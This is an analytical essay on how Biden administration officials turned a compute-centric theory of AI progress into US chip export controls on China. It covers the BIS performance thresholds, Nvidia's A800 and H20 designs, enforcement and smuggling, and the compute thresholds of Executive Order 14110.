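Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, became deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security. His post was part of both the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates security policy. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he held senior White House roles from March 2021 to June 2022, so he had left before the rule came out. Government records obtained by the newspaper show that Matheny hired Buchanan from CSET under a law that lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, and assigned him to AI policy. Buchanan held several posts, the last as special adviser on AI.

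Tarun Chhabra, also from CSET, was the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. Former officials described him to The Wire China as a key architect of the controls who got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to go along with them. Chris McGuire was a State Department civil servant who had worked on nuclear arms control with Russia and then directed research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He began in the science office and moved to the NSC, where he became Chhabra's deputy. With the NSC's economics staff, they looked for chokepoints in the chip supply chain and for legal powers that would let the government use them. Buchanan also includes Saif Khan and Teddy Collins in the small group that arrived in 2021 already convinced that compute mattered.

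Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the group access. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, he recalled that he created the NSC's technology directorate "from whole cloth" and that staff banged on his door to keep chip controls on his agenda during crises. Buchanan recalled that Sullivan gave the group "a lot of rope" while Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine occupied nearly everyone else. Buchanan also remembered being told in a meeting that he had worked out the theory, but that the people in the room were dealing with practice.

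### From strategy paper to rule

During the transition, the officials had instructions to prepare export controls on chipmaking equipment, the core of CSET's published plan. They then extended the plan to AI chips themselves, including chips that foreign companies made with American technology. To cut China off from certain kinds of chip, they used the foreign direct product rule, which the Trump administration had aimed at a single company, Huawei.

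Khan had advised the government to keep allowing chip sales to ordinary Chinese customers. Blocking those sales was unnecessary if the aim was only to stop China from making advanced chips, but it was needed if officials thought that compute drove AI and that the United States should stay ahead in AI. The extension of controls from chipmaking machines to chips is therefore the clearest sign of the compute-centric theory's influence on the policy.

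The steps that followed are known with very different degrees of certainty.

| Date | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2021 | The Principals Committee, the NSC's cabinet-level group, approves an internal technology strategy paper | Recollection: one former official, interviewed in September 2025 |
| Late 2021 | The first plan for controls is ready | Recollection: the same interview |
| Early 2022 | Biden signs off on the controls | Recollection: The Wire China's reporting in 2025 |
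| August 26, 2022 | The government tells Nvidia that it needs licenses to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China | Contemporary: Nvidia's securities filing |
| September 16, 2022 | Sullivan announces the goal of the largest possible lead | Contemporary: the speech |
| October 7, 2022 | The Commerce Department issues the controls | Contemporary: the rule |

The Carnegie Endowment study attributes the delay to high-level deliberation and a dispute between departments, while The Wire China reports that Biden had approved the controls by early 2022 and that talks with Japan and the Netherlands were moving slowly. Both could be true if Biden approved them in principle and left his departments to argue over the details. The main idea seems to have been settled early. Two people told The Wire China that Sullivan asked at a Christmas party in 2021 why the United States would not do to Russia what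 it was planning to do to China. After the invasion of Ukraine two months later, Washington applied the same rule to Russia.

Events outside the theory strongly influenced the timing of the rule. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In August 2022 House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile launches and large naval and air exercises. One former official told the Carnegie researchers that China's reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". Another told The Wire China that the controls were not a direct response, though the exercises made acting seem more urgent. A plan had been ready since late 2021, so Pelosi's visit can help explain the date of the rule but not its content.

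### "The start of the scaling curve"

According to the Carnegie Endowment study, the NSC's technology staff assumed "an exponential correlation between computing power and AI capabilities over time". They concluded that small actions at "the start of the scaling curve" would have large long-term effects, so they had to move fast. Both claims come from a September 2025 interview with one former White House official, so they are better evidence of how that official remembers the reasoning than of what the 2021 strategy paper said.

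In the formula that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, each added chip lowers the loss, or prediction error, by less than the one before. A literally exponential link between compute and capability would mean that each added chip brings a larger gain.

An exponential does appear once time enters the picture. Suppose the compute in the largest training runs grows g-fold every year. After t years, the formula gives

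loss = starting loss × g^(−0.05t)

which is an exponential decline. At Epoch AI's figure of about fivefold growth a year, the loss falls by roughly 8% annually. The words "over time" therefore rescue the officials' assumption, but the exponential comes from spending on chips and data centers. The scaling law turns that growth into a much slower improvement in the models.

How much a small early action matters later depends on how it affects the rival's growth in compute. The table compares two cases for a country that would otherwise have matched American growth of fivefold a year. In the first, controls halve its compute once. In the second, they slow its growth to threefold a year, a rate chosen only for illustration. The excess loss figures come from the 2020 formula.

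| Years after the controls | Compute halved: excess loss | Compute halved: time behind | Growth slowed: excess loss | Growth slowed: time behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 5 months | 2.6% | 4 months |
| 3 | 3.5% | 5 months | 8% | 11 months |
| 5 | 3.5% | 5 months | 14% | 19 months |

A one-off cut to a rival's compute leaves it five months behind permanently, whereas slowing its compute growth opens a smaller gap that keeps widening. The officials were counting on that widening gap. McGuire later described the thesis as "boiling the frog", meaning that controls would hurt more each year as frontier models needed more chips. The argument depends on China's compute growth staying slow. But imposing controls early also gives China more years to build its own chip industry, and the gap would close again if that industry eventually let Chinese compute grow faster than American compute.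 The scaling law does not predict which effect will be larger.

To assess the risks, the NSC staff worked with the Pentagon and the science office and informally consulted the leading AI laboratories. The laboratories had the best data on scaling, but belief in scaling was also strongest there, so an official who relied on them was unlikely to hear the case against it.

### The case from Treasury and Commerce

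The departments agreed that some controls were necessary but disagreed over how far to go and whether the controls would work. The NSC, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department wanted more; the Commerce Department, the US Trade Representative and the Treasury wanted less, and the Treasury was the most vocal.

Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, wanted to keep China dependent on American technology for longer. A former senior Treasury official told the Carnegie Endowment researchers that the department expected China to catch up whatever Washington did. It reasoned that the United States would have leverage in any later negotiation over AI while China's AI ran on American technology. A ban would give up that leverage and push Beijing to develop its own chips, and China could end up about as capable as before and less dependent. The department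 held this view while well aware of China's record of stealing intellectual property.

Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, shared the Treasury's outlook, according to a former White House official. Her best-known remark on the subject, that trying to hold China back is "a fool's errand", dates from December 2024 and is poor evidence of what she thought in 2022. Between those dates, she pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments hard to match the American controls.

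Supporters of the controls answered that Beijing had already decided to stop depending on the United States. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, recorded in September 2025, Chhabra traced that decision to the first Trump administration's actions against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei. He said China usually buys a technology until its own companies can make it, then pushes out the American supplier. He challenged anyone to name a sector where keeping China "addicted" had worked.

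Chhabra also conceded that the United States had almost no chance of stopping China's drive to make its own chips, and said the real question was what to do in the interim. The Treasury agreed with him on this point, but they differed over how valuable a few years' delay would be and whether China's dependence would ever give the United States leverage. Chhabra's challenge is fair on leverage, but it does not address the worry, which Khan had also raised, that a ban would speed up Chinese production. On chip sales, the Treasury's position in 2022 was closer to CSET's published advice than the position of the former CSET staff in the White House was.

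Accounts of industry's role are hard to reconcile. NSC officials remember "withering" opposition from companies, and one called Nvidia's lobbying "a scorched-earth campaign". The Carnegie study says that lobbying helped to slow the decision. But it also reports that officials worked in relative secrecy to hide the scale of the plan from China, and The Wire China reports that the 2022 controls surprised Nvidia. Companies may have lobbied against controls in general without knowing what was coming, or former officials may be confusing the opposition before October 2022 with the louder opposition afterward.

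Biden sided with the NSC. Former officials recall that he told his staff to "use a scalpel" on the controls but to "go for the jugular" in competition with China more broadly. The dispute still made the rollout more cautious, and officials planned to update the controls each year as chips improved.

### How sure the officials were

McGuire said in a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, that some of his colleagues had been "100% convinced" that the scaling laws would hold. He said that he and others had thought this was a strong possibility but far from guaranteed, and that they had all expected the return on the policy to be "very positive, no matter what".

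The evidence that AGI figured in their thinking is thin. The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* reports that in 2022 Sullivan organized a planning exercise out of the White House Situation Room on an AI arms race with China. It covered outcomes from trade wars to real wars and possibly the arrival of AGI. Governments plan for unlikely events with serious consequences, so the exercise shows that officials took AGI seriously, but not that they expected it soon. The Carnegie Endowment study makes the stronger claim that officials saw restrictions as essential to winning a race to AGI. Its note for that sentence names a White House summary of Biden's November 2022 meeting with Xi Jinping and links to a McKinsey explainer on AGI, but cites no interview. McGuire says that the group never tied its case to AGI or to a sudden explosion in AI capability.

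McGuire's claim about returns is an argument about decisions under uncertainty. He spelled out only the case in which AI chips matter a lot, where he considered the controls obviously good policy. The table adds the other cases.

| What turns out to be true | Impose controls | Keep selling chips |
|---|---|---|
| Compute drives AI, and China cannot soon replace the chips | The United States gains a large lead | China competes on nearly equal terms |
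| Compute drives AI, and China soon replaces the chips | A short lead, then a Chinese chip industry that owes nothing to American suppliers | China competes, but the United States keeps its sales and perhaps some leverage |
| Compute matters much less than expected | Lost sales and strained relations for a small military gain | The United States keeps its sales and loses little |

The top row supports McGuire, and the bottom row does so only if the controls bring some benefit unrelated to AI. The middle row contains the Treasury's objection, which people leave out when they argue only about whether the scaling laws will hold.

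A weaker version of the claim survives. Let p be the probability that compute drives AI and q the probability that, if it does, the controls hold China back. B is the benefit if they succeed, D the harm if they fail and China builds its own industry sooner, and c the cost that the United States pays in every case. The controls are worth imposing when

p × [q × B − (1 − q) × D] > c

With illustrative values of B = 10, D = 4 and c = 1, the left side is 2.1 when p is 0.7 and q is 0.5, and the controls pass easily. They still pass if p falls to 0.4, which gives 1.2. So McGuire was right that an official did not have to be certain about scaling. But if q drops to 0.3, the left side is 0.14 when p is 0.7 and only 0.2 when p is 1. Controls that probably will not work therefore fail the test even if the official is certain about scaling.

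The officials seem to have spent less effort on whether the government could enforce the controls. Buchanan told ChinaTalk in 2025 that the best counterargument he never heard, during a debate that lasted more than a year, was that the US government lacked the capacity to enforce them. The agency responsible, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, was chronically short of money. Buchanan rejects the argument because he thinks the government could and should build that capacity.

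Sullivan told ChinaTalk that officials had considered Chinese retaliation before they imposed the controls, including the possibility that Beijing would restrict exports of rare earths, metals that American industry buys mainly from China. They kept the controls narrow partly to avoid provoking retaliation. He also admitted that the administration's efforts to reduce this dependence had not gone nearly far enough.

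Sebastian Mallaby, the podcast's host, also argued that by treating China as the adversary, the administration gave up the chance to recruit it into a joint effort to keep powerful AI away from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire replied that the group had considered this and rejected it. In his view, Beijing regards arms control as a trick that helped the United States win the Cold War, so there was "no chance" of cooperation in good faith, and joint management would be far riskier than a large American lead. That may be right, but McGuire underestimated the value of cooperation by setting it at zero. In November 2024, two years into the controls, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, must control decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The agreement was modest, and it can support either side's argument, since China was willing to discuss some dangers of AI and the controls had not prevented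 it from doing so.

Khan had also proposed two options between a ban and free sales, which were controls on chipmaking machines alone and a reporting system for large chip purchases. Either would have cost American chip designers less than a ban, and reporting would have let officials wait for better evidence on scaling. The argument against waiting is that officials could not take back chips sold in the meantime.

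### "As large of a lead as possible"

On September 16, 2022, three weeks before the rule appeared, Sullivan announced the goal behind it. He said the United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations" ahead in certain technologies. According to the Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff*, he called this the "sliding scale" approach and said it no longer suited the strategic environment. He said the country had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" because technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips were foundational.

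This was a large change. Eighteen months earlier, the commission where McGuire had directed research had recommended a lead of at least two generations, which many people in Washington considered ambitious enough. Later summaries have blurred the difference. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes the "Sullivan doctrine" as an effort to stay several generations ahead, which is closer to the goal Sullivan abandoned.

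Chhabra defends the change by comparing it with Cold War policy. He told ChinaTalk that Western governments did not aim to keep the Soviet Union just two generations behind, and that this goal became popular after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no major adversary planning for war against it. His argument is about rivalry between states, so it would apply to any important military technology.

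The Carnegie Endowment study gives another reason, which does depend on the theory. Enough older chips can supply the same total computation as fewer new ones, so a lead of two generations would not hold China back for long if China could ignore the extra cost and electricity. By Khan's 2021 estimates, a country cut off at 16 nm would pay five times as much for the same computation, so a fixed budget would buy a fifth as much. Under the 2020 formula, that would raise its models' loss by only 8%.

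The same formula has no threshold at which a lead becomes large enough. Even a hundredfold advantage in compute leaves the rival's loss only about 26% higher. An official who aims for the largest possible lead always has a reason to tighten the controls again and, unlike one who aims for a two-generation lead, needs some other standard to judge when they do too much harm. McGuire still argues that a larger lead is always better, but that would settle whether to extend the lead only if doing so had no drawbacks.

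Sullivan applied other standards in practice. On October 13, six days after the rule, he described the strategy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strong protection for a few critical technologies. The two slogans are compatible, since one limits how many technologies the government protects and the other sets how strongly it protects them. But AI chips have many civilian uses, so restricting them also restricts a good deal of ordinary commerce. One former senior official told the Carnegie researchers that the phrase meant "too many things to too many people, even within the administration".

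### The reasons officials gave in public

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that officials justified the chip controls by citing nuclear weapons and cryptologic modeling, the calculations used to make and break codes. He insists that everything in that justification was true. The rule also restricted China's ability to build and maintain supercomputers, which are used for such work.

Chhabra was franker in an interview with Jordan Schneider the same year. He said language models were "a big focus" when the controls took effect, but the use of the chips in computers that model nuclear explosions or help design weapons was the easiest thing for people to understand. He added that such uses are real but not on a scale that export controls would really affect. Schneider guessed that they take up between half a percent and two percent of the chips. Chhabra was by then working for Anthropic, which lobbies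 for export controls and sells language models, so he had some reason to stress the AI rationale in hindsight. But his remark about weapons uses is more believable because it weakens the official justification for a policy he helped design.

The AI rationale was public. Four days after the rule was issued, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies published *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI*, which the Carnegie Endowment study cites. Officials may have emphasized this rationale less simply because almost nobody would have accepted the error rate of language models as grounds for a major trade restriction. In October 2022, ChatGPT's release was still more than a month away, and few people outside the laboratories believed in scaling laws.

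The emphasis still mattered, because the two rationales support different policies. If the danger is a weapons laboratory that needs a small number of chips, the natural response is to refuse sales to that laboratory and watch for front companies. Barring sales to the whole country adds little, since a determined government can usually smuggle in a small number. A country-wide ban makes more sense if the danger comes from very large numbers of chips held by commercial AI companies. Chhabra linked those companies to the military by arguing that, after the Chinese authorities silenced Jack Ma, the founder of the internet company Alibaba, no Chinese technology company could refuse to help the security services, and that companies already selling them cloud computing would sell them AI as well.

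Chhabra's remark also weakens the claim that the controls would be worthwhile "no matter what". If compute turned out to matter little for AI, the chip ban would need another justification. The obvious one is that it harms Chinese weapons research, but by Chhabra's account that harm is slight. The controls on chipmaking machines would be easier to justify in this case, because they limit the supply of advanced chips for every military purpose.

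## How the theory became chip thresholds, October 2022 to December 2024

The compute in a training run depends on how many chips a developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run. A chip seller doesn't know that total, so to write the theory into law, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needed a property of the chip itself that the seller could look up before shipping it.

After the Cold War, export controls mostly covered goods with an identifiable link to a weapon, such as a chip hardened against radiation. In an interview with Schneider and Zhang (2022), *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, Wolf, a former BIS official whose law practice represented many of the affected companies, said the new rule reached several steps further back from the weapon: modern weapons need advanced computing, which needs advanced chips, which need special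 machines and people to service them. He added that nearly all uses of the items in the rule were commercial.

### The two tests of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required sellers to get a license to send a chip to China if the chip reached two thresholds, one for processing speed and one for its links to other chips. The bureau would review most applications with a presumption of denial.

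A seller calculated the processing score by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold was 4,800, which a chip reached with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. AI chips can usually do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the score is about the same for both.

BIS set the link threshold at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting traffic in both directions over all the chip's connections to other chips except its working memory.

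Link speed mattered because the largest models don't fit on one chip. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, while Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip when GPT-3 came out, holds at most 80 gigabytes. Storing the model takes at least five A100s, and training it requires several times more memory. The chips have to exchange intermediate results throughout the run, and a chip waiting for data does no useful work. Gregory Allen explained in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* that the White House was trying to limit the controls to chips designed for networking in data centers that train and run large models. China could still buy fast chips meant to work alone, such as those in game consoles.

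### How the A800 escaped

By Nvidia's specifications, the A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its NVLink connections to neighboring chips carry 600 GB/s. The A100 therefore reached both thresholds, the second exactly.

Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but a 400 GB/s link. BIS had covered any chip that users could program to reach 600 GB/s, and Nvidia said they could not do this with the A800. The company later made a similar version of its newer H100, called the H800.

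The slower link had little effect on customers. If A100s spend 80% of a 100-day training run calculating and 20% waiting for data to cross their links, links two-thirds as fast would lengthen the run to 110 days, because the transfers would take one and a half times as long. Engineers can often reduce the delay by having the chips calculate while data is moving. NVLink also joins only the chips inside one server, typically eight. Separate network cables join the servers into a large cluster, and the A800 left that network unchanged. In Nvidia's own A100 systems, it carries about 25 GB/s in each direction per chip. The link speed BIS had picked identified data-center chips well but had much less effect on how large a cluster a buyer could build.

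### Supercomputers and foreign factories

BIS also required licenses for many less powerful chips and computers if the seller knew they were going into a Chinese supercomputer. It defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. With a ten-foot ceiling, that volume would cover slightly less floor space than a basketball court.

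Scientists use 64-bit arithmetic to simulate physical processes, including nuclear explosions, while AI developers mostly use 16 bits or fewer. The definition therefore fits the weapons rationale better than the compute-centric theory, though it also covers AI clusters. About 5,100 A100s reach 100 petaflops at 64 bits. The same chips could train GPT-3 in about a week if they ran 16-bit calculations at a third of their top speed.

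Since TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, ordinary export controls would have missed many shipments. BIS wrote new versions of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and for supercomputers. American law now covered a chip made abroad if it reached the thresholds, its production used American software, technology or equipment in specified ways, and the seller knew it was going to China. BIS applied a wider version to 28 Chinese organizations, including supercomputing centers, the National University of Defense Technology and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii. The new rules also stopped Chinese designers from having powerful chips made in Taiwan.

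### Why chip controls needed equipment controls

When Nvidia disclosed its license requirement in September 2022, critics objected, much as Khan had, that a ban would hand American companies' customers to Chinese suppliers. Nvidia had about 95% of AI chip sales in China, according to an estimate cited by CSIS. Allen thought the critics' reasoning was sound but that they had seen only part of the policy. He reasoned that gaining customers would do Chinese chip designers little good if no factory could make their best chips.

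BIS therefore restricted machines for making three kinds of chip in China:

- logic chips, which do the calculating, with the three-dimensional transistors that factories generally use at 16 nm and below
- short-term memory chips (DRAM) at 18 nm and below
- long-term memory chips (NAND) with 128 or more layers of storage cells.

A factory already making such chips also lost access to much older equipment. Americans needed a license to help it, for example by servicing its machines, and BIS restricted components that China could use to build its own machines. The cutoff for logic chips was close to the 16 nm option in Khan's 2021 decision tree, which he had thought more likely to last than a stricter one. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had only just begun mass production at 14 nm, eight years after Intel. CSIS concluded that Washington was trying to push China below its current level, not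 just hold it there.

The equipment controls took effect on October 7, two weeks before the chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security later defended the haste in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), writing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key machines and stockpile parts.

Buyers had more time before controls applied to Dutch and Japanese machines. In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding that all three would restrict advanced equipment, but they did not publish its terms. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect that July, and Dutch controls on ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines followed in September. Neither government named China as the target.

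China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. ASML attributed much of the increase to earlier orders for less advanced machines, so the figures don't measure stockpiling alone. But they show that Chinese factories bought a great deal of equipment while the allies were still putting their controls in place. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) also revised the American equipment controls.

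### Performance density replaces the link test

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that chips outside its thresholds could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It rewrote the thresholds so that exports of the A800 and H800 would need licenses.

The new text has no link test. BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the test, but the thresholds it published do not include one, and the National Law Review told its readers that the test was gone. BIS renamed the processing score Total Processing Performance (TPP) and gave a clearer formula:

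TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second (in trillions) × bit length

The 2 is there because each step is one multiplication and one addition. BIS then added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced circuitry in square millimeters. The new thresholds for data-center chips were as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for sales to China |
|---|---|---|
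| 4,800 or more | Any | License, with refusal presumed |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License, with refusal presumed |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice, to which BIS could object |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice, to which BIS could object |

BIS wanted to stop customers from buying many small chips in place of a few large ones. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimeters and a density of 6.04. If Nvidia cut the design in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, far below the threshold of 4,800, but its density would still be 6.04 and it would still need a license. A quarter of an A100, with a TPP of 1,248, would not need a license, but a buyer would need four times as many chips and have to connect them all. The thresholds of 4,800 for TPP and 5.92 for density are both slightly below the A100's figures, which suggests BIS used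 the A100 as its reference.

The change brought the law closer to the theory. Scaling laws concern total compute, but the 2022 rule applied to each chip separately and relied on the link test to identify chips that could work together. The performance density test more directly limits total compute by making it harder to combine small chips into a large total.

Dropping the link test created a problem because many graphics cards for video games calculate as fast as data-center chips. Among chips not designed or marketed for data centers, BIS exempted those with a TPP below 4,800 and allowed sales of faster ones after advance notice, including Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,285. To distinguish gaming chips from data-center chips, BIS now had to consider the seller's intended use instead of relying on a physical measurement.

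BIS also changed how it explained the controls. In 2022 it had mentioned AI mainly alongside supercomputers, weapons design and surveillance. In 2023 it warned about "frontier" models and the chips that could train them, and said such models could help a military with planning, missile targeting and cyberattacks. This explanation is better evidence of the theory's place in the policy than later interviews, because officials published it at the time. But it came out eleven months after ChatGPT, so it cannot show how much weight they gave to language models in 2022.

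### The H20 and the importance of memory

Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to stay under the new thresholds. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the threshold of 2,400. Its density is about 2.9, just under the threshold of 3.2. The table compares the H20 with Nvidia's earlier chips, using the company's specifications. The last two columns exclude sales to listed organizations and supercomputers, which had separate rules.

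| Chip | TPP | Link (GB/s) | Density | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Restricted in 2022? | Restricted in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | 2.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | 3.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | 4.0 | No | No |

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's processing speed, so a developer would need almost seven H20s to match one H100 in a training run limited by processing speed. But its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor, delivers data about 20% faster than the H100's.

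Memory bandwidth matters for inference because a chip has to read nearly all of a standard language model's parameters from memory to produce one token for one user. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read that amount about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times, so neither can produce more tokens per second than that for one user. The calculation needs only two operations per parameter, or 140 billion per token, which the H20 could do more than 2,000 times a second. Most of the H20's processing power therefore goes unused, as does even more of the H100's.

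When a chip serves many users at once, however, it can produce a token for each of them every time it reads the parameters, so processing speed becomes the limit and the H100 is much faster than the H20. The H20 was therefore poor for training, very good for some kinds of inference and ordinary for others.

TPP measures a chip's top speed when data always arrives in time. It was a reasonable choice for officials thinking about training, since the scaling laws they relied on include training FLOP and have no term for memory. But it left out much of what makes a chip useful for running a finished model. This mattered more from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers by computing for longer during inference. The theory was probably not the only reason for the omission. BIS also wanted a simple test, and it said it was trying not to interfere unduly with commercial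 trade, which gave it a reason to leave some useful chips on the market.

### Memory and equipment in December 2024

On December 2, 2024, BIS restricted HBM itself, which it described as critical to both training and inference. Sellers needed a license to send China a stack that delivered more than 2 GB/s per square millimeter. A stack of HBM3, the type used in the H20, delivers up to 819 GB/s from about 110 square millimeters, or roughly 7 GB/s per square millimeter. BIS believed that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this threshold.

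HBM was also a chokepoint. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States made it in large quantities. Huawei could design its own AI processors and have them made in China, but it still needed foreign memory for them. BIS used the foreign direct product rule to extend its controls to the Korean companies. By then, according to Reuters, Huawei and other Chinese companies had been stockpiling Samsung's HBM for months.

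The restriction did not apply to memory already mounted beside a processor in a finished chip. A Chinese company could no longer buy six stacks of HBM3 for its own processor, but it could still buy an H20 with the same kind of memory attached. Washington did not restrict the H20 until April 2025, and it later changed its policy on the chip more than once.

The same package covered 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 companies to the government's list of restricted organizations. It did not add CXMT, the Chinese memory maker, which was trying to produce HBM. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to equipment made abroad, but exempted Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries. Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies mattered most, therefore kept control of their own exports.

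### What Buchanan would have done earlier

Buchanan told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that the policy had held up well and that he would have liked "to do even more, even faster". He said he would have used the performance density test in 2022, restricted HBM sooner and considered using the foreign direct product rule to ban sales of chipmaking equipment to China outright, without waiting for the Dutch and Japanese.

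If the rules had included the density test from the start, they would have blocked the A800 and H800 about a year sooner. The test would not have stopped the H20, which complied with it, so Nvidia might have designed a similar chip sooner. Earlier controls on HBM would have addressed the weakness that the H20 exposed, but only if they had also covered memory inside finished chips.

An outright ban on chipmaking equipment might have achieved the most. Jordan Schneider, the interviewer, pointed to a chart showing that exports of this equipment to China had doubled after the controls began. But a ban would also have carried the greatest risk, because it meant overriding two allies whose cooperation Washington needed to service and track the machines. Khan had advised keeping such measures for cases where cooperation had failed. The administration did not impose a ban even in December 2024.

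All three changes address problems that were clear by the time Buchanan spoke. His account shows what he learned from those problems, but it isn't evidence that he or his colleagues had asked for a memory limit in 2022.

### Whether the government could enforce the rules

Buchanan said he never heard the enforcement objection during the internal debate. Part of that objection was that China might use subsidiaries to get around the rules.

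In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centers. According to CSIS, the National University of Defense Technology went on using the latest Xeons, which it bought through shell companies. Officials took this as a reason to ban sales to the whole country, since BIS would no longer have to work out which Chinese buyers were fronts for the military. But under a country-wide ban, BIS still has to identify buyers in other countries that are fronts for Chinese customers.

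By October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was citing reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China. It responded by extending the license requirement to about 40 more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. It also gave exporters five new warning signs to look for. It only asked for comments on possible rules for cloud computing, which Khan had described as a "backdoor" in 2021.

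Smuggling is harder to measure. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. By comparison, the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI switched on that year, among the largest in the world, had 100,000 chips. The estimate is very uncertain, and chips smuggled in small lots are less useful for training than the same number in one cluster. But the policy depended on keeping China's total compute down, and smuggling on that scale would be a large breach of the controls.

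The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had few people to enforce the rules. In 2022 it expected the first rule alone to add about 1,700 license applications a year. Gina Raimondo complained in December 2023 that the bureau's budget was about $200 million, the price of a few fighter jets. Much of the work therefore fell to sellers. A seller broke many of the new rules only if it knew, or had good reason to know, where a product was going.

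To support his reply that the government could build the capacity, Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the administration had probably hired more than a thousand people for AI work in 2023 and 2024. He also said he would strengthen enforcement if he could do it again. The hiring shows that an administration can build expertise quickly when it wants to, but the new staff were spread across many agencies, and Buchanan did not say that any of them were hired to enforce chip controls. His reply is a good argument for giving BIS more money, but it does not answer the objection as it stood in October 2022, when officials had to judge how much the controls would achieve with the bureau they had.

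## How compute became a measure for AI policy at home and worldwide, 2023 to January 2025

Until late 2023, Biden's officials had used compute mainly to decide what China could buy. On October 30, 2023, about two weeks after BIS tightened its chip thresholds, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used compute to determine which American AI developers had to report to the federal government.

The chip controls rest on the assumption that the United States can withhold compute and that doing so slows a rival. A domestic reporting rule requires only that capability rises with compute and that compute is easy to measure, so someone who thought the chip controls would fail could still have supported it. In January 2025, BIS combined the two ideas in a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and advanced models.

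### The thresholds of Executive Order 14110

Biden issued the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), partly under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defense. Companies had to report if they were developing a "dual-use foundation model", defined as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that posed a serious security risk, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

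A company cannot check whether a model meets the last part of that definition until it has trained the model. Biden told the Commerce Department to write technical conditions and update them regularly, and he set numerical thresholds to apply in the meantime.

| What a company had to report | Threshold | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | About 320 times GPT-3 |
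| A model trained primarily on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations in training | About a third of GPT-3 |
| A computing cluster | Capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data center, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second | About 50,000 H100s at 8 bits, or 100,000 at 16 bits |

Developers above the model thresholds could train a model without permission, but they had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters (its "weights") from theft, and how the model had done in red-team tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave. Cluster owners had to report where their machines were and how much computing power they had.

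A cluster that just met the cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second could reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or less than 12 days, at its theoretical top speed. At 40% of top speed, it would take 29 days. A company with 10,000 H100s, far below the cluster threshold, could also reach the model threshold, but it would need almost ten months at the same utilization and 16-bit precision.

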